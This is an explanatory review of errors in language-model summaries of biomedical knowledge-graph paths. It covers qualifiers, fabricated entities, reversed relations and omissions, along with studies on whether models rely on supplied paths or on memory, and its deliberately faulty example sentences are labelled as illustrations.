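# Errors in language-model summaries of biomedical knowledge graphs, and what grounding prompts do about them

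## Knowledge-graph paths and what a faithful summary must keep

A biomedical knowledge graph is a database of entities, such as drugs, genes, proteins and diseases, and the labelled relations between them. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as "aspirin inhibits COX-1". Triples that share entities form paths, and a path from a drug to a disease can suggest how the drug might act on it. Raw paths are tedious to read, so developers ask large language models to summarize them in a paragraph.

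A model's summary of a knowledge-graph path can differ from the records in ways a reader will not notice. It may name a protein that the records do not contain, reverse a relation, or leave out the conditions under which a fact holds. Developers try to prevent this with grounding instructions (prompt sentences telling the model to use only the supplied data, or to mark what is missing), required output formats, and checks on the finished text. Few researchers have tested any of these on summaries of graph paths. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as summarising clinical notes, and some of it comes from models that have since been replaced.

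### Triples and paths

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs*, write a triple as (s, r, o), for subject, relation and object. A path is an alternating sequence of entities and relations, (e₁, r₁, e₂, r₂, …, eₖ), in which every step (eᵢ, rᵢ, eᵢ₊₁) is a triple in the graph. Its length is the number of relations, so a path with k entities has length k − 1. The order of subject and object usually matters. Swapping them changes the meaning of "protein A inhibits protein B", though not of "protein A interacts with protein B".

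The following path is illustrative and comes from no particular database:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| metformin | increases activity of | AMPK | none |
| AMPK | decreases activity of | mTORC1 | none |
| mTORC1 | contributes to | breast cancer | text-mined from cell-line studies |

Metformin is a diabetes drug, AMPK is an enzyme that responds to low energy in the cell, and mTORC1 is a protein complex that promotes cell growth. The path has four entities and a length of 3. Metformin raises AMPK and AMPK lowers mTORC1, so a reader can infer from the path that metformin should lower mTORC1 and might hold back breast cancer. No triple contains that conclusion. A summary can offer it as a hypothesis, but reporting it as a recorded fact adds a claim.

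### What people use the paths for

Drug repurposing, the search for new uses of existing drugs, is a typical application. *LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (2026) points out that a statistical link between a drug and a disease is more persuasive when accompanied by an explanation of how the drug affects the disease through biological intermediates. Some systems use a language model to help explain this. In *DrugReX*, Huang, Paek and colleagues (2025) combined a graph built from the literature with model-written explanations and identified 25 candidate drugs for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias.

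The Biomedical Data Translator is a public system of this kind. The US National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS) has funded it since 2016. *Announcing the Biomedical Data Translator* (Fecho, Glusman and colleagues, 2025) describes its first public release. A user picks a question template, such as which drugs may treat a given disease, and Translator searches hundreds of open data sources and returns each answer with the graph paths that support it.

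One of their cases concerns celiprolol, a blood-pressure drug in development for vascular Ehlers-Danlos syndrome, a rare disease with no approved treatment. Nobody was sure how the drug would work in this disease. Translator returned a path of two triples: celiprolol increases the activity of the receptor gene ADRB2, and ADRB2 decreases the activity of the collagen gene COL1A1. The first triple came from DrugCentral, a drug database, and the second from text mining. The team read the path as a sign that the drug might help indirectly, through collagen.

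Other queries return more than anyone wants to read. A search for chemicals that may increase the activity of the gene MET gave 900 results before filtering, and one of them, etoposide, had nine supporting paths. Fecho and colleagues list a "summarization service" among the language-model features that were in early development or under consideration. BaranziniLab had already published code for something similar, the *Biomedical Translator Data Summarization API* (2024), which takes a Translator query with its results and paths and returns prose.

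### Qualifiers

A bare triple is often too imprecise to be useful. Translator's data follow a shared schema called Biolink Model. In this schema, a subject, predicate (relation) and object form a "core triple", which qualifiers refine. A node qualifier changes the meaning of the subject or object, and a statement qualifier changes the meaning of the whole statement. In one example from the documentation, the core triple links Ebola to severe bleeding, and the qualifiers narrow this to late-stage disease in adults, with 92% penetrance.

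A qualifier can hold even the direction of an effect. Biolink Model's *Slot* page for the field "qualified_predicate" gives the example of a chemical X that raises the expression of a gene Y. The core triple holds only "X affects Y", while separate fields record that X causes the change and that the change is an increase. A program that copies only the subject, predicate and object into a prompt therefore omits whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's expression.

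A single record can carry many qualifiers. A guide to the same schema, *reading a qualifier based statement*, breaks down an entry from the Comparative Toxicogenomics Database in which a metabolite of hexachlorobenzene raises methylation of the CDKN2A promoter, in a mutant form, inside the nuclei of HeLa cells. Without qualifiers, the entry reads only "hexachlorobenzene affects CDKN2A", which omits the metabolite, the mutation and the fact that the finding comes from one laboratory cell line.

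Some precision is lost even earlier, when engineers merge databases that use different vocabularies. RTX-KG2, a graph in the Translator ecosystem, maps more than 1,228 relation types from its sources onto 77 Biolink predicates. The *RTX-KG2* paper acknowledges that this trades semantic precision for simpler reasoning, and suggests using qualifiers to recover the precision.

Biolink Model treats provenance and evidence as metadata, outside the meaning of the statement. For judging a summary, it makes more sense to count the type of evidence as a qualifier too. In the third triple of the metformin path, for example, a reader who learns that mTORC1 contributes to breast cancer, but not that a text-mining program took the claim from papers on cell lines, will trust the claim more than the record warrants. Biolink Model's *Enum* page on agent types warns that text-mining tools are prone to misread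 concepts and relationships and can miss the context of the original finding, and it advises users always to consult the source text. The information needed for such a caution is available, since each assertion from NCATS Translator's Text Mining Knowledge Provider includes supporting evidence from the text and publication metadata, according to its *Text Mining Knowledge Provider (TMKP)* page.

### How a path becomes text in a prompt

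A program has to choose a path and put it into words before a model can summarise it. The choice matters because two well-connected entities can have many paths between them. The DrugKLM system in *Large Language Models Meet Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Mechanistically Grounded Therapeutic Prioritization* (2026) retrieves shortest paths from the PrimeKG graph and scores each one with a geometric mean, which lowers the score of any path with a weak step. It keeps up to ten paths for each drug–disease pair.

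The program then swaps identifiers for names (NCBIGene:1029 becomes CDKN2A), turns relation labels into verbs, and pastes the result into a prompt template. *AI-powered TargetMap* calls the product of this conversion "event texts". In the templates of Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026), in *HypoKG*, a benchmark for writing biochemical hypotheses, the slot for the path is a placeholder named path_text. The metformin path might arrive there as:

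metformin → increases activity of → AMPK → decreases activity of → mTORC1 → contributes to → breast cancer

Every arrow in this string is correct, but the string omits the qualifier. BaranziniLab's interface makes this easy to do because it accepts a name and a list of paths as plain strings for each result, with no separate field for evidence or context. If the string lacks the qualifier, the model never receives it, and a scorer can detect the omission only by comparing the summary with the graph rather than with the prompt.

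Wording also affects how easily a person or machine keeps the direction of each relation. In the celiprolol case, Translator's screen first states that "COL1A1 is downregulated by ADRB2", then gives celiprolol as the cause of ADRB2's increased activity. Both statements put the effect before the cause, so a summary in the active voice has to reverse the word order of both without changing what acts on what.

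### Faithful and true

A summary is faithful if the supplied data support everything in it, whether or not the data are true. This distinction matters because graphs contain plenty of doubtful material. Biolink Model describes even a "knowledge assertion", a statement that someone puts forward as true after assessing direct evidence, as likely but not definitively true.

A summary can faithfully repeat every fact in a knowledge-graph path and still explain nothing, because valid facts don't always form a mechanism. Okonkwo and colleagues asked three experts in biochemistry and metabolic disease to review the 550 paths in their benchmark, which run from enzymes to rare diseases. The experts judged none invalid but classed only about 40% as directly supported at each step. The rest consisted of valid database entries but ran through heavily connected nodes, such as pyruvate carboxylase deficiency,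 and needed interpretation before they could be read as mechanisms.

Fecho et al. report an experiment showing that a path linking a compound to a disease does not mean the compound will work as a drug. Their colleagues used Translator to pick six compounds with possible effects on genes related to CAMSAP1, whose loss causes a rare syndrome with seizures, and tested them on mutant worms. Salicylic acid (a derivative of the aspirin they had selected), amantadine and quercetin reduced convulsions and paralysis. Epigallocatechin gallate increased them, resveratrol had no effect, and the spermidine result was inconclusive. These results do not refute any single triple, because the assay tested whether the compounds helped the worms. An accurate summary of the epigallocatechin gallate paths would therefore have been as faithful as an accurate summary of the quercetin paths. Hazra and Anandaram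 (2026), in *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing*, make the general point that an explanatory path does not establish efficacy. For candidates picked by their closeness to a disease in a network, they also ask for evidence that the drug moves its target in the right direction, at an exposure patients can reach, in the relevant disease.

The gap also affects how researchers check summaries. Zhou and colleagues compare a model's medical claims with UMLS, a reference resource of 3.4 million concepts. This tests whether the claims agree with established knowledge, but a claim can pass and still have no basis in the path given in the prompt.

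### Three ways to be unfaithful

A fabricated entity is a gene, drug, disease, identifier or finding that appears in the summary but not in the supplied data, even if it is real. A synonym does not count as fabricated, so a summary may say "AMP-activated protein kinase" where the data says "AMPK". Genes and proteins are harder to score because Translator, like its sources, deliberately merges some of them. A scorer has to decide in advance whether a gene's name may stand for its protein.

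A summary can misstate a relation in two ways. A reversal swaps the subject and object, so "AMPK decreases the activity of mTORC1" becomes "mTORC1 decreases the activity of AMPK". An alteration keeps both entities in place but changes the relation between them. It may flip the sign ("AMPK increases the activity of mTORC1") or only overstate the claim, as when "contributes to" becomes "causes".

An omission is the loss of an entity, triple or qualifier that the summary's task required it to keep. Khoruzhaya, Varyukhina and colleagues (2026), in *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for medical summarisation studies, argue that without the clinical context nobody can tell whether a model missed something important or filtered out something redundant. Prompts for summarising graph paths also differ in what they require. The summary prompt in *Assessing LLMs for Serendipity Discovery in Knowledge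 Graphs* (2025), which covers paths for drug repurposing, calls for about 200 words with as many specific biomedical terms as possible. One of the prompts of Okonkwo and colleagues instead instructs the model to find the single most meaningful transition, to ignore weak or generic edges and not to narrate the path. Leaving out AMPK would clearly be a fault under the first prompt but may be what the user asked for under the second.

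### Scoring a faulty summary

Suppose that a model receives the metformin path with its qualifier, under an instruction to report all of it, and produces this:

"Metformin, acting through LKB1, activates AMPK, which suppresses mTORC1; breast cancer raises mTORC1 activity."

Three counts locate the damage.

| Measure | Definition | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Entity precision | entities in the summary that the supplied data contain, divided by all entities in the summary | 4/5 |
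| Triples stated correctly | supplied triples that the summary states with the right entities, relation and direction, divided by all supplied triples | 2/3 |
| Qualifiers kept | supplied qualifiers that the summary preserves, divided by all supplied qualifiers | 0/1 |

The summary names metformin, LKB1, AMPK, mTORC1 and breast cancer, of which only LKB1 is missing from the path. LKB1 is an enzyme that activates AMPK, and biologists have studied its role in metformin's effects, so a pharmacologist might well accept the phrase. It is still unfaithful, because a reader who takes the paragraph as a report of the database will believe that the database linked LKB1 to this path, and may cite or act on evidence that nobody retrieved.

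The summary keeps the direction and sign of the first two triples, and "activates" and "suppresses" are fair paraphrases. It reverses the third, a plausible error because many tumours do show high mTORC1 activity. It also omits the phrase about cell-line evidence. Counting the first triple as correct is open to dispute, since the summary inserts LKB1 into it. Penalising the insertion only under entity precision avoids counting one mistake twice, but a stricter scorer could also mark the triple wrong and report 1/3.

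A measure based only on names would miss most of this. Okonkwo and colleagues compute "path entity coverage", the share of a path's intermediate entities that the text mentions. Here the intermediate entities are AMPK and mTORC1, and the summary mentions both, so it scores 2/2. They rightly present coverage as a diagnostic of entity use, not a measure of quality. Software can automate all of these counts, but it adds mistakes.

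### Why published error rates are hard to compare

The faulty summary is a single sentence with an error in it, so its error rate is 100% both per summary and per sentence. The rate is one in three per supplied triple and one in five per entity. The summary makes four claims (that metformin acts through LKB1, that it activates AMPK, that AMPK suppresses mTORC1, and that breast cancer raises mTORC1 activity), and the path supports two of them, so the rate per claim is one in two.

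Across many summaries, a difference in how errors are counted can look like a difference between models. If 100 summaries each have ten sentences, with two triples per sentence, and 20 of the summaries contain one wrong triple each, the error rate is 20% per summary, 2% per sentence and 1% per triple.

Published figures mix these units. Khoruzhaya and colleagues cite a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation in which reported hallucination rates ranged from 1.47% to 61.6%, depending on task complexity and evaluation method. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication* gives a per-output rate of about 2–7% for clinically relevant hallucinations or distorted qualifiers, whereas Asgari and colleagues counted errors in clinical notes per sentence. Comparing the radiology range with a per-sentence rate is little help in judging which model or prompt is safer, and none of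 these figures comes from graph paths.

Excluding claims can shift a rate as much as the choice of unit does. Zhou and colleagues label a claim "unverifiable" if they cannot match its entities to their reference graph. They deliberately leave these claims out of further scoring, so that they score only claims the graph can help assess. But a claim about a gene that does not exist would also match nothing, so it would be excluded without lowering the average.

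## Whether the model uses the path or its memory

A summary can match its path even if the model did not rely on the path. Most of the metformin path is textbook pharmacology, and a model given only the drug's name could write that metformin activates AMPK, which suppresses mTORC1. A scorer would count both triples as correct. This matters when a path contains something new, unusual or wrong, because a model that writes from memory (what it learned in training) will describe the familiar biology instead of what is in the path. To test whether a model uses the path or its memory, researchers have withheld or scrambled the path, examined the model's internal activity, and supplied facts that no model could have learned.

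### Two influences on each word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and on the model's weights, which hold what it learned in training.

*Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2025) draws on earlier research to describe which parts of the model use the path and which supply its memory. Attention heads let the model use earlier tokens, including the triples in the prompt, and some heads copy those tokens forward. Feed-forward layers hold associations from training, such as which words tend to follow a drug's name. This division is simplified, but it explains how a model can attend to the right triple and still write something else.

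The path and the model's memory often favour the same word. After "AMPK suppresses", the path and the pharmacology literature from training both make "mTORC1" likely. After "metformin", however, training also makes "LKB1" likely, and nothing in the path rules it out. This is one way a summary can come to include an entity that is not in the data.

Li and colleagues argue that bare triples constrain a model weakly. A triple such as "Einstein, played_instrument, violin" gives its fact once, without the repetition and related words that usually accompany the main facts in a passage of prose. They suggest that the model then represents the fact poorly internally and relies more on memory. This is plausible, but their experiments use only triples, so they cannot show that prose would do better.

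Ieng, Sahri and colleagues (2026), in *OMNIA*, compared triples with sentences by asking the small model Mistral-7B whether candidate facts written in each format were true. When the prompt also contained similar facts from the graph, sentences did better on the general-knowledge graph CoDEx-M, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.91 against 0.84 for triples. Triples did better on the lexical graph WN18RR, with 0.87 against 0.72 for sentences, partly because labels such as "theophrastaceae.n.01" make misleading sentences. Judging a fact is a different task from reporting it, but these results give no reason to expect that rewriting triples as prose will always help.

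A model can also rely on memory to interpret a relation. The database defines its relations in a schema, which the prompt rarely includes. In *GraphMERT* (2025), a language model that extracted triples from text misread the biomedical relations of UMLS by applying its own broader sense of the words, even with several examples in the prompt. The same could happen when a model reads "affects" or "contributes to" in a path.

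### HypoKG: writing with and without the path

Okonkwo and colleagues tested directly whether a biomedical path changes what a model writes. Their 550 paths link 417 enzyme-related sources to 366 rare diseases. For 94.5% of the paths, a PubMed search found no paper that mentioned both ends, so the models had probably not read about the whole connection, though they would know many of its steps.

Six models each wrote one hypothesis per path under four prompt conditions, for a total of 13,200. Other language models then scored every hypothesis from 1 to 5 on relevance, mechanistic detail, testability, novelty and "evidence proportionality", which measures how well the strength of a claim matches the evidence the writer had. Three experts also rated evidence proportionality for a sample of 55 paths.

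| What the prompt supplied | Total score (5–25) | Relevance | Proportion to evidence | Experts' rating of proportion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source enzyme only | 12.43 | 1.01 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| Full path, with instructions to build on the most meaningful step | 15.14 | 2.91 | 2.81 | 3.48 |
| Full path, with instructions to weigh the steps before writing | 14.96 | 2.90 | 2.78 | 3.18 |
| Source enzyme and disease only | 16.68 | 3.37 | 2.58 | 2.11 |

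The models scored highest overall when they saw only the two endpoints. Higher novelty scores (3.58 against 2.78) accounted for more than half of this condition's lead over the 15.14 condition.

In one worked example, the path runs from the gene CDO1 through cyanoamino acid metabolism to the gene AGXT, and then to primary hyperoxaluria type 1, a disease of excess oxalate. A hypothesis written from the full path described the CDO1 link as tangential and restated the textbook role of AGXT. A hypothesis written from the endpoints alone proposed that a lack of CDO1 diverts cysteine into making glyoxylate, which raises oxalate. The second hypothesis is more novel and received a higher total score (15 against 14), but nothing in the prompt supported it, so it would be a fabricated finding in a summary of the path.

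Models scored higher on proportion to evidence with the full path than with the endpoints alone, averaging 2.81 against 2.58. The difference is statistically significant but fragile, because about half of it comes from GPT-4o, which scored 0.75 higher with the path. Without GPT-4o, the average difference falls to about 0.12. GPT-4o was also the only model whose primary judge was Qwen3-235B, since GPT-4o judged all the others. Llama-3.3-70B and BioMistral-7B scored slightly higher on this criterion with the endpoints alone than with the path and the instruction to pick one step.

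The prompts and the scoring rules also favoured the path. Both full-path prompts included a warning that some steps were weaker than others, which encourages cautious wording. The endpoints-only prompt had no such warning, but the judges' instructions capped the score at 3 for any endpoints-only hypothesis that contained an invented, unsupported link without acknowledging uncertainty. The two judges also agreed less on this criterion than on any other (correlation 0.668).

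The experts' ratings are stronger evidence. The experts read the four hypotheses for each path in random order, without condition labels. They rated the best full-path condition 1.37 points higher than the endpoints-only condition, about six times the gap in the judges' ratings. They preferred the path-based hypotheses on 90.3% of paths, and all three experts flagged the endpoints-only hypothesis as speculative for 50 of the 55 paths. They may sometimes have guessed the condition, because one full-path prompt asked for a separate section headed "RATIONALE" and the other asked the model to explain which steps it had ignored.

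### Shuffling the steps

To remove the difference in prompts, Okonkwo and colleagues kept both full-path prompts and both endpoints but shuffled the entities in between. The score for proportion to evidence fell from 2.805 to 2.012 with the instruction to pick one step, and from 2.725 to 2.133 with the instruction to weigh the steps first. Novelty did not change significantly. The pooled figures match the average of the five models other than GPT-4o, but adding GPT-4o's results barely changes the drop.

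A model that ignored the path would write much the same text whatever the order of the steps, so the drop in scores suggests that most of the models read the intermediate steps. However, if a judge compares a hypothesis with a shuffled path, the score could fall even when the hypothesis stays the same. BioMistral-7B's result is some evidence against this explanation. Its score fell by only 0.023 under the instruction to weigh the steps, which would be surprising if judges marked down everything that came with a shuffled path.

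A model can also read the path without reporting it faithfully. Shuffling creates false steps, and a model might detect that they make no sense and write from memory instead, which would lower its score.

### Which models used the path, and which parts

Seeing the full path and weighing its steps, rather than seeing only the source enzyme, helped some models much more than others. It raised the total score by 4.16 points for MedGemma-27B, 4.08 for GPT-4o, and 3.14 for both Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B, but by only 0.62 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.05 for BioMistral-7B. MedGemma, which has medical training, was the only model to score higher with the path than with the endpoints, and the difference was small (16.26 to 16.02). Oddly, shuffling lowered Llama's score for proportion to evidence by 0.857, even though the path had hardly helped it. Llama seems to have read the path but been unable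 to build a good hypothesis from it.

When the prompt named only the enzyme, the models usually wrote about common conditions such as fatty liver disease, Alzheimer's disease and type 2 diabetes. Okonkwo and colleagues call this "disease-drift bias". The relevance score of 1.01 makes the bias look worse than it was, because the judges compared each hypothesis with a rare disease that the prompt did not mention. Still, the result shows that the models tended to fill gaps in the data with common diseases from memory. A summariser given a path with a missing or unclear disease name might do the same.

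On long paths, the models also concentrated on one strong step and dropped the source or the disease, which the researchers call "local subgraph collapse". Seeing the path helped most, by 4.72 points, when the path crossed between types of biological data four times. The gain was only 0.33 points at eight crossings, but 2.11 at nine. Hypotheses written from full paths named only about a third of the intermediate entities.

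The prompts explain some of this neglect, since neither full-path prompt asked for every step and one told the models not to feel pressure to connect the source to the disease. HypoKG therefore cannot show how often a model would drop a step when asked to keep them all. Its most useful finding for summaries is that the intermediate steps do influence the text, at least in the stronger models. It also shows that a well-written mechanism is poor evidence of that influence, since the models wrote the highest-scoring mechanisms without seeing any intermediate steps.

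### Measuring reliance inside the model

Li and colleagues looked for signs of reliance in Llama-2-7B's internal activity. They gave the model questions about films, each with about 20 triples, and computed two measures for every answer.

Path Reliance Degree (PRD) tracks attention. For each answer token, it takes the share of attention that falls on the triples along the shortest path between the question's entity and the correct answer, and subtracts the share that falls on everything else. Averaged over all answer tokens, layers and attention heads, this gives:

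PRD = mean(attention on path − attention elsewhere)

The score ranges from −1 to 1. The researchers treat a high score as a warning because a model that focuses too heavily on the shortest path may miss other relevant triples.

Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) compares the answer with the supplied triples. The model represents each answer token t as a vector hₜ and each triple i, on or near the path, as a vector gᵢ. SAS finds the closest triple for each token and averages over the T tokens of the answer:

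SAS = (1/T) Σₜ maxᵢ cos(hₜ, gᵢ)

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A low score suggests that the model used the triples less and its memory more.

In 5,000 answers, wrong answers had clearly lower alignment (an effect size of 0.60) and slightly higher path reliance (0.18). The error rates were as follows, with each measure split at its median:

| | High alignment | Low alignment |
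|---|---|---|
| High path reliance | 9.5% | 10.9% |
| Low path reliance | 5.0% | 22.2% |

Low path reliance occurred in both the best group and the worst, so it means little without the alignment score. It was also low only relative to the other groups. The average PRD of the four groups ranged from 0.701 to 0.754, so roughly 85% to 88% of attention fell on the path in every group.

Neither measure predicts errors well. The researchers report AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as riskier than a random correct one, where 0.5 is guessing. Path reliance alone reached 0.55 for Llama-2-7B and 0.51 for Qwen2.5-7B, and alignment alone reached 0.63 for both. Combining the two measures gave 0.66 and 0.67. The AUC rose to 0.83 and 0.85 only when the detector also used surface features such as answer length and the number of commas. Those features suit short lists of film titles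 or names, and there is little reason to expect them to work on paragraphs about drug mechanisms.

The measures would also need changes to work on path summaries. When the prompt contains little except the path, heavy attention to the path is desirable. Alignment looks more promising, but a reversed relation uses the same words as the original triple and may align with it almost as well. Both measures require access to a model's internal states, which commercial providers rarely give.

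### Facts the model already has

If a model has already learned a fact, supplying it should change the model's answers little. *Knowledge-Graph Grounding Helps LLMs Only for Out-of-Training Knowledge* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) tested this with four OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1-nano to GPT-5.2. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru work at samyama.ai and used its graph database, so they had an interest in finding that graphs help, but their main result on public medical data was that the graph did not help.

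The first test used multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set modelled on the US medical licensing exam, with facts from the public graph PrimeKG. In the simpler set-up, a program searched for relevant entities and pasted their triples into the prompt. In the other, GPT-4.1 wrote database queries and corrected them when they failed. The second test used a graph of fictional drugs and diseases, whose facts no model could have learned. The final test mixed 24 textbook facts with 80 invented ones in one graph. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models when GPT-4.1 wrote the queries.

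| Questions | Without the graph | With the graph |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA, with PrimeKG | 71.3–92.7% | 72.7–92.0% |
| Invented facts | 21.3–23.3% | 98.7–100% |
| Mixed graph, textbook facts | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed graph, invented facts | 22.5–32.5% | 100% |

On MedQA, no model's accuracy changed by more than 3.4 points in either set-up, which is within the margin of error for 150 to 200 questions. An eight-question pilot had shown a gain of 25 points for the weakest model and a loss of 12.5 for the strongest, but this pattern did not appear in the larger sample. On invented facts, the models went from guessing among four options to near-perfect scores.

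The near-perfect scores weaken the claim that bare graph data constrain a model poorly. The models followed terse query results almost every time when they had no remembered answer to use instead. But the task was easy, because a single lookup gave the answer and the model only had to match it to one of four options.

A model can sometimes guess a fact that is newer than its training data. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also asked about 13 drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration approved in 2026, after most of the models were trained. Without the graph, the models chose the right drug about 84% of the time, because drug names contain clues. The ending "-penem", for instance, marks a class of antibiotics. The clear exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, which the models got right in only 1 of 12 attempts. A summary of a path about a newly approved drug can therefore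 contain details that the model guessed from the drug's name.

Joy and Su (2025), however, found large gains from retrieving public data in *Federated Knowledge Retrieval Elevates Large Language Model Performance on Biomedical Benchmarks*. Their system, BTE-RAG, uses BioThings Explorer to query 61 biomedical sources and turns the resulting triples into short sentences. They tested it on 798 questions from DrugMechDB, a curated database of drug mechanisms, about which gene matters most to how a drug treats a disease. Retrieval raised the accuracy of GPT-4o mini from 51% to 75.8%, and that of GPT-4o from 69.8% to 78.6%.

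Both studies tested GPT-4o mini, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference, but the questions probably can. On its own, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 82.7% of the exam questions but only about half of the gene questions. A model can fail to recall a fact that is public, and even one that was in its training data. Retrieval may also have helped with the form of the answer, since Joy and Su required an exact match to a gene symbol and the retrieved sentences contained candidate symbols.

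Extra data can also do harm. Retrieval corrected 245 of GPT-4o mini's wrong answers and 119 of GPT-4o's, but the net gains were about 198 and 70. If the corrections and net gains were counted in the same run, retrieval also made nearly 50 of each model's correct answers wrong.

How much context helped depended on the question. For 201 questions about metabolites, the models did best with only the most relevant fifth of the retrieved sentences. The number of answers that closely matched the reference rose from 28 to 51 for GPT-4o mini and from 30 to 53 for GPT-4o. For 842 questions that gave a disease and a biological process and asked for a drug, the gain was small (from 129 close matches to 144 for GPT-4o), and it almost disappeared when the researchers removed more than 40% of the sentences.

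These studies scored answers rather than summaries, and a model can answer correctly from either the path or its memory. On familiar biology, a summariser's accuracy is almost no evidence of whether it used the path. A developer who tests a summariser only on well-known pathways will probably overestimate how faithful it will be on the obscure paths that interest drug-repurposing teams.

### Graphs that are deliberately false

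If the supplied graph contradicts what a model learned, the output shows whether the model used the graph or its memory. *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs* (2023) introduced a design that later researchers have reused. It keeps the structure of a real graph but replaces the entities with either fictional ones or real ones of the same type. Using real entities makes the facts false, so they can contradict what the model learned. Fictional entities don't create this conflict because the model has learned nothing about them.

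In the master's thesis *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (Politecnico di Milano), Dell'Oro took 1,462 general-knowledge questions and altered their answers wherever they appeared in the questions' graphs. A model wrote the alterations, guided by an example in which "Benjamin Franklin" becomes "Thomas Washington" (slight), "Yi Zhou" (significant) or "Benjamjam Franklerford" (comical). A further version replaced most answers with meaningless eight-character strings. Two existing systems, Graph Constrained Reasoning (GCR) and Reasoning on Graphs (RoG), selected paths, and GPT-4.1-nano used those paths to answer the questions. The prompt told it to rely solely on the paths and warned that the answer might look wrong.

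The most telling cases are questions that GPT-4.1-nano had answered correctly without a graph and for which the system then found a suitable path:

| Alteration | GCR: followed the path | GCR: gave the true answer | RoG: followed the path | RoG: gave the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 72% | 11% | 57% | 26% |
| Significant | 59% | 13% | 46% | 24% |
| Comical | 69% | 12% | 50% | 31% |
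| Meaningless string | 28% | 28% | 8% | 50% |

With unaltered graphs, the model's answers matched the paths 95% of the time under GCR and 93% under RoG. The full GPT-4.1 was not clearly better on altered graphs. Under RoG, with the first three kinds of alteration, it gave the altered graph's answer about half the time and the true answer about 30% of the time, though Dell’Oro tested it on only 86 questions.

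True answers are the clearest sign that the model used its memory, because the alterations had removed those answers from the graph. The other errors are harder to interpret, because the prompt usually contained several paths, many of them irrelevant, and a model could follow the wrong one without using memory. The meaningless strings also point to a risk in biomedical work. If a program fails to replace an identifier with a name, the model may treat the identifier as noise and substitute something familiar.

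*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) describes similar failures on questions that require two linked facts, one of which the researchers had changed. The models often ignored the change and answered from memory. At other times they relied so heavily on the supplied fact that they failed to combine it with other knowledge the question required.

Models do much better when they only have to put triples into words. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models sets of one to nine triples and asked them to express each set in one or a few sentences. The triples contained local Czech and Slovak facts, or false or fictional versions of them. This task is close to summarising a path, though the triples were not biomedical and did not have to form a chain.

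False triples barely reduced faithfulness. On a scale of 1 to 5, with the model Kimi K3 as judge, false inputs scored 0.049 lower than true ones and fictional inputs 0.030 lower. For the two largest models together, the averages were 4.94 for true inputs and 4.92 for false ones. Even this penalty may come from the judge, which gave higher scores than human annotators did, especially for true inputs. With another judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview, the penalty was 0.177. Kochelka and colleagues trust that judge less because its scores matched human scores less closely, and they point out that relying on it alone would have led to a much stronger conclusion.

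Many of the facts were obscure, which is one reason for caution. The largest models could tell true, false and fictional inputs apart only a little over half the time, and the smallest did no better than chance, so the models often had no memory for the input to contradict. But the large models were about equally faithful to inputs they classified as true and those they classified as false (4.94 and 4.92). Small models added unsupported information to 3.6% of the outputs for inputs they classified as true, 7.2% for those they classified as false and 12.8% for those they classified as fictional. For large models, the figure was 0.6% or 0.7% in every group.

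In some cases, models still relied on memory instead of the triple they were given. When a triple dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote the true year, 1620, despite a prompt to keep every value exactly. Ieng and colleagues saw the same tendency in Mistral-7B. When they used a simple prompt to have it turn 500 candidate triples, some of them false, into sentences, it changed the meaning of 38, often by making a false statement plausible. A more explicit prompt eliminated these changes.

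A correction like the one to the battle's date would be hard to spot in a biomedical summary. If a text-mining error had reversed a drug's effect in the database, the model might state the accepted effect instead. The summary would then be true but unfaithful to the record, and a curator reading it would miss the error.

Dell'Oro's results probably differ from those of Kochelka and colleagues largely because the tasks differed, although the models and scoring did too. A question encourages a model to answer from memory, whereas an instruction to put each triple into words leaves it little to add. Path summaries fall between the two. A prompt that asks for every step in order resembles the task of Kochelka and colleagues, and large current models can probably follow it while adding little from memory. A prompt that asks how a drug might treat a disease is closer to HypoKG, where models wrote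 convincing mechanisms without seeing any intermediate steps.

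## Invented entities and identifiers

The faulty summary of the metformin path added a real entity, LKB1. A model can also invent a name, give a drug the wrong database number, or merge two entities with similar names. The sentences below are made-up examples of each.

| Kind of fabrication | Sentence in the summary | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Real entity from memory | "Metformin, acting through LKB1, activates AMPK." | LKB1 exists, but not in the path |
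| Nonexistent name | "AMPK suppresses mTORC1 and mTORC9." | Biologists know of no complex called mTORC9 |
| Right name, wrong identifier | "Metformin (DrugBank DB00313) activates AMPK." | DB00313 is valproic acid, an epilepsy drug; metformin is DB00331 |
| Blend of similar names | "AMPK suppresses mTORC1, a coactivator of the protein CREB." | The description fits CRTC1, a different protein with the older name TORC1 |

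A specialist would probably catch mTORC9, but few people would notice that DB00313 is metformin's identifier with two digits swapped. A program that looked up DB00313 would load the record for the wrong drug. Under a strict scoring rule, even the correct identifier counts as fabricated, because the path contains no identifiers. Harmless additions like that are better counted separately.

Real entities that a model adds from memory are easy to accept because they are often correct. *A systematic assessment of large language models' knowledge of rare diseases* reviewed 130 symptoms that two commercial models had linked to genetic diseases. The symptoms came from body systems for which Orphanet, a rare-disease database, listed nothing under that disease, since these seemed most likely to be invented. Published case reports supported 42.3% of them and another database already listed 27.0%, which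 left 30.7% invalid. A reader who checked such additions against the literature would accept most of them, although Orphanet listed none of them. The drift towards common diseases in HypoKG was a similar error.

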